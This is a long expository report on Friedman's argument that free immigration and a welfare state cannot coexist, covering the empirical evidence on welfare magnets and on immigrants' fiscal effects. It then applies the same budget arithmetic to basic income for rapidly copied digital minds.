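# Friedman's claim about free immigration and the welfare state, and its parallel in the copying of digital minds

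## What Friedman said and how his argument works

Milton Friedman (1912–2006), an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1976, held that a country cannot have both free immigration and a welfare state, a claim this report calls Friedman's dictum. Free immigration means that anyone who wishes may enter a country and live there. A welfare state guarantees its residents a minimum of income or services and pays for it out of taxes. Friedman argued that if every arrival has a right to the guaranteed minimum, people will keep coming to collect it until the state cannot pay.

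An argument of the same form applies to digital minds, meaning minds that run as software and whose interests may matter morally. Software is easy to copy. If each copy has a claim to an income, copying adds claims on the budget much as immigration does, and possibly much faster. The immigration argument is older, and most of what Friedman said about it survives in the transcripts of two talks, from 1978 and 1999.

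### The 1978 lecture

Friedman gave the lecture "What Is America?" at the University of Chicago. The recording is part of the Free To Choose Network's series *Milton Friedman Speaks* (1978). Bryan Caplan, an economist who defends open borders, has published the text in the newsletter Bet On It, and the main passage on immigration is in *Friedman Contra Open Borders (1978, part 1)*.

Friedman said that almost all Americans would call free immigration before 1914 a good thing, but would say no to having it today. He thought both answers were right in a sense, because free immigration to jobs differs from free immigration to welfare. Before 1914, people came only if they expected to do better by working, so both they and the residents gained. That reasoning no longer holds once the state promises every resident a minimum, whether or not he works. Friedman took the extreme case, in which each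 person has a right to an equal share of one pot, and argued that free immigration would then bring everybody down to the same level. He immediately added, "Of course, I'm exaggerating," and said that things would go in that direction, but not quite so far.

Friedman also said that illegal immigration from Mexico was good for the migrants, for the United States and for its citizens, but "only good so long as it's illegal," a conclusion his restrictionist admirers seldom repeat. He reasoned that illegal migrants did not qualify for welfare or Social Security, so they went where there were jobs. With legal status they would qualify, and the advantage would be gone. He used this example to show how bad laws turn useful acts into crimes and so weaken respect for law in general, and did not offer it as a policy.

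In the questions afterwards, which are in Bet On It's *Friedman Contra Open Borders (1978, part 2)*, someone asked how he could square open immigration with his own negative income tax. This was a scheme that Friedman had proposed in 1962, under which people below an income threshold receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, gives the formula. In slightly different letters it is

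B = G − rY

where B is the payment, G is the guarantee to a family with no earnings, Y is what the family earns, and r is the rate at which the payment shrinks as earnings rise. Friedman later suggested a guarantee of $3,600 a year for a family of four, in 1978 dollars, and a rate of 50 per cent. A family that earned $2,000 would receive $2,600 and have $4,600 to live on. At earnings of $7,200 the payment would reach zero. Below that point a family keeps half of every extra dollar, whereas many older programmes cut the benefit by a full dollar for each dollar of earnings and left no reason to work.

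A universal basic income, a regular payment to every member of a society whether or not they work, can have the same result. If the government pays that family $3,600 and taxes its earnings at 50 per cent, the family again has $4,600.

Friedman agreed with the questioner that open immigration and the negative income tax "are incompatible." He doubted he would want a negative income tax if he were starting from scratch, with open borders and no welfare programmes. He wanted it because it was better than the existing programmes and offered a way out of them. The state could hold the payments roughly steady while the economy grew, and free immigration might eventually become possible again.

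This concession makes the argument more general than the famous sentence suggests. Friedman disliked American welfare because its programmes overlapped and punished work, and he proposed the negative income tax to fix both faults. He still thought a negative income tax was incompatible with open borders. The difficulty he saw therefore comes from guaranteeing an income, however well the state designs the guarantee, so it also applies to a universal basic income.

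### The 1999 answers

Twenty-one years later Friedman, by then 87, lectured by teleconference to a meeting of the International Society for Individual Liberty in Costa Rica. In the question session, someone asked whether the United States should open its borders to all immigrants. "Unfortunately, no," Friedman replied. "You cannot simultaneously have a welfare state and free immigration." This is the best-known form of his dictum, and it appears in the transcript that Caplan published on Bet On It as *Friedman Contra Open Borders (1999)*. The video of the lecture is on Libertarianism.org as *Milton Friedman on Tides of Political Thought in Modern History*.

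His reasons were those of 1978, in harsher language. His parents had received no welfare when they arrived at the end of the nineteenth century; relatives who had come earlier helped them until they could make their own way. Where immigrants can draw benefits, he said, some will come to live at other people's expense, and the supply of such people is infinite. Another questioner wondered why Friedman would cut tariffs at once, without waiting for other countries, and yet make open borders wait for the end of the welfare state. He answered that the two were in different categories, since a welfare state does not stand in the way of free trade. (An imported car, one might add, does not apply for benefits.)

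Someone then asked Friedman whether the United States could issue a "blue card" that would let people in but give them no welfare, which seemed to meet his objection exactly. He first said that this would be fine if one could do it, then that it was not politically feasible, and finally that it was not even desirable, because a free society should not have two classes of citizens. He admitted that the question was new to him and that he was giving a first reaction.

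The blue-card answer is hard to reconcile with the 1978 lecture. Illegal immigrants are also a separate and worse-off class, since they cannot legally work and the government may deport them. Caplan, who had called the answer "appalling" at Econlib (2008), makes this point in a later commentary on the lecture. According to an article at Econlib in February 2026, a closed border also treats people unequally, because it keeps outsiders from jobs and schools that citizens may use. If equal treatment is the standard, exclusion is worse than a blue card.

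Friedman made a better objection in an email reproduced on openborders.info. His correspondent, Henryk Kowalczyk, had suggested that people should be able to come only for employment. Friedman called the proposal a good one but said it would not solve the whole problem, because it is very hard in practice to deny social benefits to immigrants who are already in the country, as California had found. He described his own doubts as nitpicking. Here he questions whether a government can keep to the restriction, and no longer treats it as wrong in itself.

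### The four premises

Friedman never set the argument out in steps, but the two transcripts contain everything it needs:

1. Entry is free.
2. Residence alone gives entitlement to the benefit.
3. Many people will come for the benefit.
4. Those who come pay in less than they draw.

If all four hold, the state cannot keep paying the benefit at its original level out of its original taxes. Friedman's examples fit this scheme well. America before 1914 had free entry, but residence brought no guaranteed income. The same goes for illegal immigration under the law of 1978 and the blue card.

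The premise that many will come for the benefit is a claim about behaviour, so only measurement can settle how far it is true. Ken Schoolland calls it the "welfare magnet theory" and rejects it, writing on the website of the society that hosted the 1999 talk.

Friedman has to assume that the average entrant is not a net contributor, meaning someone who pays more in taxes than they cost in benefits and services. Rector (2007), in *Look to Milton*, defends him on this point. By Rector's figures, a low-skill immigrant family in the United States received $30,160 a year in benefits and services and paid $10,573 in taxes, so other taxpayers covered the remaining $19,587. Rector argues that the calculation should include everything the state redistributes, not just programmes for the poor.

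Friedman's critics answer that most American redistribution goes to old people. Shikha Dalmia, in The Week's *The weaponization of Milton Friedman*, puts total spending at $2.3 trillion a year, of which $1.5 trillion goes to programmes for the elderly. Dalmia also cites a study by Alex Nowrasteh and Robert Orr of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which the average immigrant received $3,718 in benefits and the average native $6,081. Friedman's son David, also an economist, said that although immigrants may get things they do not pay for, they also pay for things they do not get.

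These figures are compatible because Rector looks only at low-skill families and includes public services, while the Cato comparison covers immigrants of every skill level and leaves out the taxes they pay. Neither establishes the lifetime balance, since a young worker who pays into a pension scheme today will draw on it later. They do show that the fiscal effect of immigration depends heavily on who comes.

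### The shared pot

The arithmetic behind the argument is short. Suppose that N residents each receive a payment b, so that the pot holds bN. Now M people enter, each of whom pays t into the pot, and everyone takes an equal share. The new payment is

(bN + tM) / (N + M)

The new payment minus the old payment b is M(t − b) / (N + M). Since M and N are positive, the payment falls only if t is less than b. The number of entrants affects only how far it falls.

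If 10 million residents share $100 billion equally, each gets $10,000. If another 10 million people enter and pay in nothing, 20 million people share the same $100 billion and each gets $5,000. If the entrants pay in $10,000 each, the total doubles along with the population and everyone still gets $10,000. If they pay in $4,000 each, the payment falls to $7,000. If they pay in $15,000 each, it rises to $12,500, and the original residents are better off than before.

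With an "infinite supply" of entrants, M grows without limit and the payment approaches t. It falls towards zero if entrants pay in nothing, and towards $4,000, but never below it, if they each pay in $4,000. This limit is the "same uniform level" of the 1978 lecture.

In practice the process would probably stop sooner, because a falling payment attracts fewer people. Suppose nobody would move for less than $6,000 a year, and the entrants again pay in nothing. People would stop coming once about 6.7 million had arrived, because the payment would by then have fallen to $6,000. The residents would have lost two fifths of their benefit, which is serious, but they would still have the rest.

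The model is crude. It holds the residents' contributions fixed, although immigration may change their wages and therefore their taxes. It also treats every entrant as average and leaves out whatever the entrants gain by moving.

### Impossible or only costly

Friedman's words support two claims. The weaker is that a welfare state makes free immigration more costly to residents. The stronger is that free immigration and a welfare state cannot exist together. In 1978 he called the combination "an impossible thing", and his 1999 sentence is just as absolute.

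In *Friedman Contra Open Borders (1978)*, a line-by-line commentary in Bet On It, Caplan mainly objects that Friedman argues that immigration would do less good than it did before 1914, but merely asserts that it is impossible. The first claim does not imply the second. A welfare state also makes free reproduction more expensive, and Caplan compares Friedman's dictum with a ban on it. Even to show that open borders would be a bad policy, Friedman would have had to weigh the fiscal cost against the economic gain. Caplan thinks the gain is very large, because a low-skilled European might have doubled his productivity by moving to America in 1914, whereas a typical low-skilled immigrant today multiplies it by five. The cost depends on how high the minimum is and how soon newcomers qualify for it. If the minimum is well below what they can earn, most will presumably work.

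"Impossible" is correct if the payment is fixed at $10,000, residents' taxes are fixed, and the state admits without limit people who pay in less than they receive, because the state would eventually have to break its promise. But a legislature can raise taxes or lower the payment, and a country that guarantees $6,000 instead of $10,000 still has a welfare state. The strong claim also requires that the payment fall so low that it guarantees nothing worth having, and Friedman's only argument for that was his remark about infinite supply.

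Friedman's own qualification counts against his strong claim. If free immigration brought everyone down to one uniform level, the guarantee would be worth very little in a world with many poor people, and the strong claim would be close to the truth. If things would only "go in that direction", as Friedman allowed, the guarantee would lose some of its value, but the loss could well be smaller than what the migrants and their employers gain. By qualifying the claim, Friedman conceded that the answer depends on the amounts, which he did not estimate.

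A complaint that Friedman was inconsistent supports the same conclusion. He argued for legalising drugs and, according to a passage at Econlib (2014), never made this conditional on ending the welfare state, though drug users can draw benefits too. He seems to have accepted some fiscal cost for the freedom to use drugs, but treated such a cost as a decisive objection to the freedom to immigrate.

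A reader's comment under Bet On It's *Friedman Contra Open Borders Round-Up* is probably the best defence of Friedman. Today's immigrants have either satisfied an immigration officer or taken serious risks to get in, and both routes favour capable and determined people. If the border were open and the benefits unchanged, the people who came might be quite different, and some might come to live on the payments. So t could be a good deal lower under free immigration than the tax records of today's immigrants suggest, though this does not justify Friedman's word "impossible".

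## Do higher benefits attract migrants?

Friedman's argument holds only if many immigrants would come for welfare benefits and if, on average, they would pay less into the welfare state than they receive from it. Economists have tried to measure both.

The welfare magnet hypothesis is the claim that benefits attract migrants. Open Borders' *Welfare magnet hypothesis* separates it into two parts. The first is that higher benefits bring more migrants. The second is that they especially attract the people most likely to claim, who tend to have few skills and poor job prospects. A surgeon, by contrast, has little use for a minimum income and some reason to dislike the taxes that pay for it. The elasticity of migration measures how strong the response is. It is the percentage change in migration that goes with a 1 per cent change in benefits. If the elasticity is 1, a country that raises benefits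 by 10 per cent gets 10 per cent more migrants. Friedman's "infinite supply" would mean an infinite elasticity.

### Borjas and the clustering of recipients

The best-known case for the hypothesis comes from the Harvard economist George Borjas. In *Immigration and Welfare Magnets*, Borjas (1999) argued that most of the cost of moving is the same however much a person gains by it. A native of Texas on welfare could get more in California, but the difference may not cover the cost of the move. An immigrant has already decided to pay for a long journey, and going to California costs little more than going to Texas. Immigrants who expect to need benefits should therefore cluster in the generous states, while natives in the same position mostly stay where they are.

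American census data fit this prediction. California's main cash benefit for families was at the median of the states in 1970 and almost the highest by 1990. According to NBER's *Immigrants Tend to Live in High Welfare Benefit States* (1999), a summary of Borjas's paper, in 1990 California had 27.6 per cent of the immigrant households that received no welfare and 37.6 per cent of those that did. For native households, the shares were 9.6 and 11.5 per cent. The gap was wider among immigrants who had arrived within the previous five years, at 28.9 and 45.4 per cent. The clustering remained when Borjas excluded Mexicans and when he excluded countries that send many refugees.

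Clustering does not prove that the benefits drew anyone, because California differed from Texas in many other ways that matter to a newcomer. Eligibility rules could also produce clustering, since a more generous programme usually covers families with higher incomes. In the negative income tax formula, the payment reaches zero at earnings of G/r, so doubling the guarantee G also doubles the income at which payments stop. A household with the same modest wage could then be a recipient in California but not in Texas, even if benefits played no part in where it chose to live. This would affect natives too, but it would affect immigrants more if a larger share of them earn close to the limit.

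Later American studies disagreed. *Immigration and the welfare state* (Allen, Fernández-Reino and Ruiz, 2025) reviews them and reports that Dodson (2001) found a magnet effect, strongest for refugees and family-sponsored immigrants. Kaushal (2005) used a sharper test, based on a 1996 federal law that shut new legal immigrants out of many benefits for five years. Some states restored the benefits with their own money, but Kaushal found no sign that immigrants then favoured those states. Family ties and existing immigrant communities seemed to matter more.

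### The Danish benefit cuts

Denmark changed its benefits for immigrants three times in thirteen years, which gives researchers something closer to an experiment. In July 2002 a new government backed by an anti-immigration party cut cash benefits for arrivals from outside the EU. Married couples with children lost up to half, other households lost somewhat less, and newcomers had to live in the country for seven years to receive the full rate. Danes and EU immigrants kept the old benefits. A centre-left government restored the full rate for everyone in January 2012, and a centre-right one brought the cut back in September 2015. The Danish government also advertised the lower rate in Lebanese newspapers, where refugees might see it.

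Agersnap, Jensen and Kleven (2020), in *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, used population registers from 1980 to 2017 to track immigration through all three changes. They compared immigrants from outside the EU, whose benefits changed, with those from inside it, whose benefits did not. Anything that made Denmark more or less attractive to both groups, such as a recession, should then cancel out. The two groups had grown at different rates before 2002, so the researchers measured each against its own earlier trend.

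For twenty years the two series moved together. After Denmark cut benefits in 2002, non-EU immigration fell below its trend over about four years, and after Denmark restored them in 2012, it took another four years to recover. It dropped again after 2015. Once the cut had its full effect, it lowered net immigration (arrivals minus departures) by about 5,000 people a year, or 4.2 per cent of the non-EU immigrants in the sample already living in Denmark.

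To turn this into an elasticity, Agersnap and colleagues divided immigrants into 12 groups by origin, marital status and number of children, and estimated

Y = βB + group effect + year effect

Here Y is a group's net immigration in a given year, as a share of the number already resident before the reform, and B is the highest monthly benefit that the group could receive. The estimate of β was 0.44 per cent of the resident group for each extra $100 a month. The elasticity is then

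ε = β × (average benefit / average net immigration)

with both averages from 2001. The result was 1.29, and it stayed between 1.29 and 1.53 when they changed the age limits or left out Syrians.

When migrants were separated by residence permit, the whole effect came from refugees and family members, who could claim the benefits. For people on work and study permits, who could not, the estimate was a precise zero. Something that put off all non-EU migrants alike is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. The result is also plausible because only about 10 per cent of refugees had a job after a year in Denmark, so for most of them the benefit was their income.

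A war that sends refugees abroad could still distort the comparison with EU immigrants, and the Syrian war overlapped with the last two benefit changes. Agersnap and colleagues therefore also compared Denmark with a weighted average of Finland, Norway and Sweden, which received refugees from the same wars but did not change their benefits. Immigration to Denmark again fell behind after 2002, caught up after 2012 and fell behind after 2015. The effect looked larger than before, but they advised against relying on its size because the method counts a refugee who settles in Sweden instead of Denmark twice, once as a loss for Denmark and once as a gain for the comparison group.

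### Adema's reanalysis

The Danish result became the standard evidence for the magnet hypothesis. Adema (2026), in a comment also titled *The Welfare Magnet Hypothesis*, argues on four grounds that the estimate is several times too large.

Net immigration is a poor base for calculating an elasticity. It can be zero or negative, which makes the elasticity meaningless, and even when it is positive, the elasticity depends heavily on how small it is. If Danish net immigration had been lower by 3,700 people every year, or about half, the same absolute fall would have produced an elasticity twice as large. Adema adds that net immigration was low in 2001, the year used for the denominator in the formula above.

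Another error was to count immigrants' thirtieth birthdays as new immigration. In 2002 Denmark also began to refuse family reunification to couples in which either partner was under 24. To keep this rule out of their results, Agersnap and colleagues looked only at immigrants aged 30 or over, and measured net immigration as the yearly change in the number of such people in the country. But that number also rises when an immigrant already living in Denmark turns 30. Many young people had immigrated in the 1990s, so the number turning 30 each year rose steeply up to 2001, and this rise would have slowed afterwards whatever happened to benefits. When Adema instead counted people who crossed the border, the average shortfall from the trend between 2002 and 2011 shrank from 3,900 a year to 1,900.

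The comparison with the Nordic neighbours has a different weakness. In 2001 Denmark took in far more Iraqis and Afghans than they did, and emigration from both countries to the whole region then fell sharply. Danish immigration would probably have dropped more than its neighbours' even at the old benefit rate. In 2012 the bias was towards a larger rise in Danish immigration, because Denmark was already receiving a large share of Syrians just before large numbers fled Syria.

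Finally, the government that cut benefits in 2002 also abolished a form of protection that more than half of asylum seekers had received the year before, stopped applications from abroad, and made family reunification harder at every age, partly through financial demands on the sponsor. Any estimate based on the timing of the 2002 cut therefore includes the effects of these measures. Agersnap and colleagues knew of this problem and relied on the restoration of benefits in 2012, when few other rules changed.

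Adema then built a new comparison for each country of origin. For Iraq, for example, Adema multiplied the share of emigrants who chose Denmark in the last year before a reform by the number of Iraqis who moved to a set of European countries in each later year. This gives the number who would have come if Denmark had kept its old appeal to Iraqis. After 2002, arrivals were 34 per cent below the prediction and asylum applications were 62 per cent below. Yet when the full benefits returned in 2012, neither rose significantly. Denmark took 6.6 per cent of the Syrians who came to these countries in 2011 and 2.9 per cent in 2015, after more than three years of higher benefits. After the second cut, asylum applications were again far below the prediction, but arrivals were close to it.

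Over the three periods combined, the elasticity is 0.28 for arrivals and 0.14 for the number of immigrants living in the country, and neither is statistically significant. For asylum applications it is 0.77, which Adema calls marginally significant, although the printed standard error of 0.205 would make it clearly significant. Contrary to the second part of the magnet hypothesis, lower benefits did not bring better-educated migrants.

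The two estimates imply very different effects. If a country halves its benefits, an elasticity of 1.3 means that net immigration falls by 65 per cent, from 10,000 a year to 3,500. An elasticity of 0.28 means that arrivals fall by 14 per cent, from 10,000 to 8,600. Part of the gap arises because the first estimate is for net immigration and the second is for arrivals. If 20,000 people arrive each year and 10,000 leave, a 14 per cent fall in arrivals is 2,800 people, or 28 per cent of net immigration, which is still less than half of 65 per cent.

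Agersnap and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They could fairly point out that their comparison with EU immigrants gave much the same elasticity without Syrians, so Adema's argument about Syria mainly weakens the Nordic comparison. They could also say that Adema's estimates are imprecise. With a standard error of 0.23 for arrivals, the elasticity could be 0.7 but hardly 1.3. The birthday problem seems the hardest to answer, since correcting for it removes about half of the measured effect after 2002 without any new assumption about where migrants would have gone. The Danish cuts probably deterred some asylum seekers and had little effect on most other people.

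### Movement inside Switzerland

Swiss municipalities pay different rates of social assistance, and people can move between them over short distances without border controls. If higher benefits strongly attracted people, they should be moving to the municipalities that pay more. In *Do Immigrants Move to Welfare?*, Ferwerda, Marbach and Hangartner (2023) followed everyone in Switzerland who received social assistance between 2005 and 2015 and found little movement towards higher benefits.

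Immigration Policy Lab's *Do welfare benefits determine where immigrants move?* reports that in a typical year 5.2 per cent of immigrant recipients moved to another municipality and claimed there, compared with 7.8 per cent of Swiss recipients. A recipient who moved from a municipality with some of the lowest benefits to one with some of the highest could gain 142 francs a month, but immigrants who moved gained 22 francs on average, and Swiss citizens 15. Using changes in benefit rates, the researchers also estimated that a municipality of 10,000 people that raised its monthly benefit by 100 francs could expect 1.2 more Swiss recipients a year and no additional immigrant recipients. Immigrants who did move tended to go to larger places with cheaper housing and more people from their own country.

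A gain of 142 francs is small compared with Swiss rents, while the gap between Danish benefits and a wage in Kabul is far larger. The Swiss result is therefore good evidence against benefit tourism between towns but weaker evidence about movement between countries. In an experiment published in *PNAS*, Adema (2025) and co-authors studied the choice between countries more directly by asking Ukrainian refugees to choose between hypothetical destinations that differed in eight respects. Jobs, wages and personal networks mattered much more to the refugees than social and child benefits.

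### What immigrants pay and draw

Higher benefits could attract many migrants without harming public finances if those migrants are net contributors, so Friedman's second assumption needs to be tested separately.

Allen and colleagues report that most estimates for rich countries put the net fiscal effect of all immigrants together between minus 1 and plus 1 per cent of national income. The effect varies widely between individual immigrants, however. The table gives estimates for the United States from *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration (2025 Update)* by Di Martino (2025), an economist at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that favours skilled immigration. Each figure is the amount that one more immigrant, with any descendants, adds to the federal budget, in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

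| Age at arrival and education | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30, no high school diploma | −$20,000 | −$130,000 |
| 30, some college | more than +$50,000 | more than +$500,000 |
| 30, bachelor's degree | +$210,000 | +$1.6 million |
| 30, advanced degree | +$300,000 | +$3.1 million |
| 10, some college eventually | −$59,000 | −$500 |
| 50, some college | +$90,000 | −$600,000 |

Age matters because a person costs the state most in childhood and old age. Someone who arrives at 30 was educated at another country's expense and has decades of work ahead. The figures leave out state and local budgets, which pay for most American schooling, so they understate the net cost of immigrants with children. They also depend on whether immigrants' descendants are counted. If they are excluded, the 30-year-old who never finished high school brings the federal government a gain of $35,000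 over 30 years instead of a loss.

British figures show the same spread. In *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration* (2025), the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government, studied people who entered on Skilled Worker visas in 2022/23. In their first year, those working outside health and care paid on average £40,300 more than the state spent on them. The surplus was £9,200 for health and care workers and £3,400 for the average adult resident of Britain. The whole group of visa holders and dependants should contribute about £47 billion over their lifetimes. But this visa requires a job above a salary threshold and excludes its holder from most benefits for years, so a surplus is expected. The committee also cites Australian lifetime estimates of plus A$198,000 for a skilled migrant, minus A$126,000 for a family migrant, minus A$400,000 for a refugee or other humanitarian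 entrant, and minus A$85,000 for the average Australian.

A migrant who comes purely for a job can still cost the treasury money. The committee estimates a net lifetime cost of around £36,000 for an overseas care worker who arrived in 2022/23, according to The Care Workers' Charity (2026), because the wage is low and the pension and health care come later. This complicates Friedman's contrast between immigration to jobs and immigration to welfare.

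The accounting choice that most affects these results is how to treat public goods such as defence, roads and public administration. One can divide their cost equally among everyone, including immigrants, or argue that immigrants add nothing to it, because an army costs the same after one more person arrives. The Migration Advisory Committee divides the cost equally, and these goods make up 31 per cent of the spending it allocates. If extra people added nothing to that cost, every migrant's balance would improve by £4,800 a year, and the surplus of a health or care worker would rise from £9,200 to £14,000. The true added cost is probably between the two, since a larger population needs more roads, and Britain sets its defence spending as a share of the economy, which immigrants enlarge.

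The same choice helps to explain a very favourable American estimate. A Cato Institute study, quoted in ITEP's *Cato Institute* (2026), estimated that immigrants produced a surplus of about $14.5 trillion between 1994 and 2023. According to Radio Free (2026), Cato assigned immigrants none of the cost of pure public goods, the largest item of government spending in its accounts. Cato also found real differences in what immigrants and natives use. Education, for example, cost less than $50,000 per immigrant and about $105,000 per native (Fortune, 2026).

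The number of years counted can matter as much. In the committee's model, British residents' foreign partners, who need no job offer to enter, cost the state £109,000 each over a lifetime, but The Spectator Australia points out that they bring in £35,000 over the first two decades. A government that looks only a few years ahead will therefore see a gain. A guaranteed income is a long-term promise, so the lifetime figure is the relevant one.

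Friedman assumed that immigrants pay in less than they draw. This is false for young skilled workers, but often true for people who arrive late in life or with little education. In most countries it is also true for refugees, at least at first.

### Choosing a country under closed borders

All of these researchers studied people whom some state had let in, or who had a claim to protection. Agersnap and colleagues say they measured where migrants go "conditional on migration". Because Denmark is small, they would not expect its benefit rates to determine whether an Afghan leaves Afghanistan, only whether he then goes to Denmark or Sweden. Adema likewise takes the number of people who leave each country as given and examines only how many of them chose Denmark. Free immigration would add people who now stay at home because no country would admit them, and neither elasticity covers those people.

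The benefit changes were also modest compared with the case Friedman was considering. Even after the cut, a refugee in Denmark could expect about as much as in the other Nordic countries, once housing support is included, and more than elsewhere. Nobody has observed what happens when a rich country offers its full minimum income to anyone in the world who moves there. An elasticity of 0.28 might hold in that case too, but a small percentage of a very large number of possible migrants could still be more people than the budget could support.

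The fiscal estimates have the same gap, because they also cover only people who got past the entry rules. Open borders would also admit many ambitious young people who cannot get a visa today, so the average fiscal effect might move either way. Friedman's claim is about a country with both open borders and higher benefits than migrants would get at home. The Swiss towns had open borders between them but nearly equal benefits. Denmark's benefits were much higher than those in the countries its refugees came from, but its border was guarded.

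## What happens when digital minds can be copied and each is owed an income

The migrants in these studies had to cross a guarded border or, inside Switzerland, pay for a move that gained them little. Digital minds could multiply without doing either. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a state could quickly run out of money if every copy had a claim to a basic income.

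### The basic-income argument

Anyone with suitable hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If a mind is software, its copy is already an adult, whereas human reproduction takes nine months and produces a baby. People can also build more hardware as long as the minds that run on it earn enough to pay for it. The population of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially, or even faster, until it reached some other limit. Changes that take human populations centuries might take a fraction of a lifetime.

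Shulman and Bostrom assume that some digital minds could have at least as much moral status as humans. Such minds would seem to have as good a claim to public support as anyone else.

A common proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI is a universal basic income paid for by taxes. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could fund a basic income worth 11 per cent of GDP without new taxes once AI was about five to six times as productive as existing automation. But the amount each recipient gets also depends on how many recipients there are. If rapidly copied minds have the same claim as humans, Shulman and Bostrom write, "fiscal capacity could be quickly exhausted." As the copies multiplied, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the lower amount a digital mind needs.

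They also consider unequal payments, with the money going wherever it does the most good. Humans would do no better under this system, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

The parallel with Friedman's claim is structural. Free copying takes the place of free immigration, and a copy qualifies for an income by existing, as an immigrant qualifies for welfare by living in the country. The 2020 draft does not mention Friedman or immigration policy, though it does remark that states give more welfare to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners who could benefit more. The published version, Shulman and Bostrom (2021), *Sharing the world with digital minds*, is a chapter in *Rethinking Moral Status*. Its abstract is nearly identical to the draft's, as is a sentence on copying quoted in *Digital Minds*, a survey of research questions.

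### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a state has a fixed $200 billion a year for basic income and 10 million human residents, so each gets $20,000. A human needs $10,000 a year to live, and a digital mind needs $100 to cover electricity and the use of hardware. There are 10,000 digital minds at first. They qualify for the payment immediately, and their number doubles every month. These figures are illustrative, but Shulman and Bostrom suppose a similar gap in costs, in which the energy one human uses in a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

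After t months the equal payment is

$200 billion / (10 million + 10,000 × 2^t)

It falls below $10,000 when there are more than 10 million copies, which takes ten doublings. The last column of the table shows what it would cost to pay everyone only what they need, $10,000 for a human and $100 for a copy.

| Months | Copies | Equal payment | Cost of paying by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $19,980 | $100.0 billion |
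| 5 | 320,000 | $19,380 | $100.0 billion |
| 10 | 10.2 million | $9,881 | $101.0 billion |
| 12 | 41 million | $3,925 | $104.1 billion |
| 15 | 328 million | $592 | $132.8 billion |
| 17 | 1.3 billion | $151 | $231.1 billion |

After five months, humans have lost only about 3 per cent of their income. Five months later they can no longer live on what remains, so a government that waited for clear signs of trouble would have little time to act.

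### Payment by need

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Mathers disputes that equal status requires equal payment. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair discrimination. If humans need more than digital minds do, a state may presumably pay them more.

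This seems right, and it answers the claim that fairness would force human incomes below subsistence. But the guarantee still becomes unaffordable eventually. In the example, humans receive $100 billion in total, and the other $100 billion can support a billion copies. The number of copies passes a billion during the seventeenth month.

The example is unfair to Mathers in one respect, because it assumes that copies multiply equally fast under both rules. With an equal payment of $20,000 and a running cost of $100, whoever controls a copy's income could keep $19,900 a year or use it to run another 199 copies. If each copy receives only the $100 it needs, nobody has a reason to make copies just for the payment. The number of copies might then grow much more slowly, but it would not necessarily stop growing, since an employer might want more workers or a mind might want company, and the guarantee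 would pay to run the new copies.

Need is also harder to define for a digital mind. On faster hardware, a mind can live through several years of experience in one calendar year, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to the speed, at least at first. If $100 pays for a year at human speed, $1,000 would pay for ten years of experience in the same calendar year. The state would have to decide whether the mind needs one year of experience or ten.

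Humans might also face pressure to become digital. *Em Redistribution*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that aid systems may encourage or even require recipients to become "ems", digital versions of human minds, because ems cost less to support. In the post's example, the state would save $9,900 a year on each person who switched.

### Running costs and hardware

With payment by need, the time until the money runs out is

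T = D × log₂[(B − hN) / cK]

where D is the time in which the copies double, B is the budget, h is the payment to each of N humans, c is the cost of one copy, and K is the number of copies at the start. In the example this gives 16.6 months. Because of the logarithm, more money helps surprisingly little: a budget of $400 billion would last about seven weeks longer, and one of $2 trillion about four months longer. A waiting period of a year before copies qualified would add 12 months. But if copies doubled every year instead of every month, the original $200 billion would last for more than 16 years. The rate of growth matters far more than the size of the fund.

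Growth depends on hardware, which is the weakest part of the argument in the near term. Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive. Shulman gave some figures in a later interview, Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. A human brain runs on 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $18, so $100 a year would be plausible for machines as efficient as brains. But a chip that could do roughly as much computation as a brain cost tens of thousands of dollars at the time. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the price of a newer one at about $60,000 and attributes it partly to limited production capacity. If a $30,000 chip ran one mind and lasted five years, the hardware alone would cost $6,000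 a year.

A high cost per copy would not by itself protect the budget. At $6,000 each, the spare $100 billion would support fewer than 17 million copies, and if they still doubled monthly, payment by need would fail after about 11 months. A shortage of chips would help. Shulman mentions a possible output of 10 million chips a year. If each chip ran one copy and never wore out, one year's output would be enough to bring the equal payment down to human subsistence, but reaching the billion copies at which payment by need fails would take a century.

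But chip output would hardly stay constant for a century. The introduction to the interview suggests that a fully automated economy might copy all its components every few months. If the number of copies doubled every three months, payment by need would last about four years.

Energy would limit the number of copies only much later. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that energy may become a bottleneck only after people have created digital minds in large numbers. Shulman estimates that the Earth could sustainably use enough energy to run 50,000 brain equivalents for each living person. For the 10 million humans in the example, that would be 500 billion copies, 500 times as many as the budget can support.

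### Falling wages

The example also assumes that the copies add nothing to the budget. At first this would probably be far too pessimistic. Copies need no childhood or schooling, and they could work without sleep. Shulman points out that a mind working every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn close to $1 million. Taxes on such a worker would far exceed any basic income, so everyone's payment from the shared pot would rise.

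Unlimited copying would push those wages down. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) explains how this could happen with "uploads", digital copies of human brains. He imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. She will agree if she expects the copy to have a life worth living, which requires that its wages, plus the interest on any wealth it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay it. Lawyers who reason this way will keep making copies until the wage falls to their minimum. A few such lawyers are enough to bring down wages for the whole profession, and most of the other lawyers, human or digital, lose their work.

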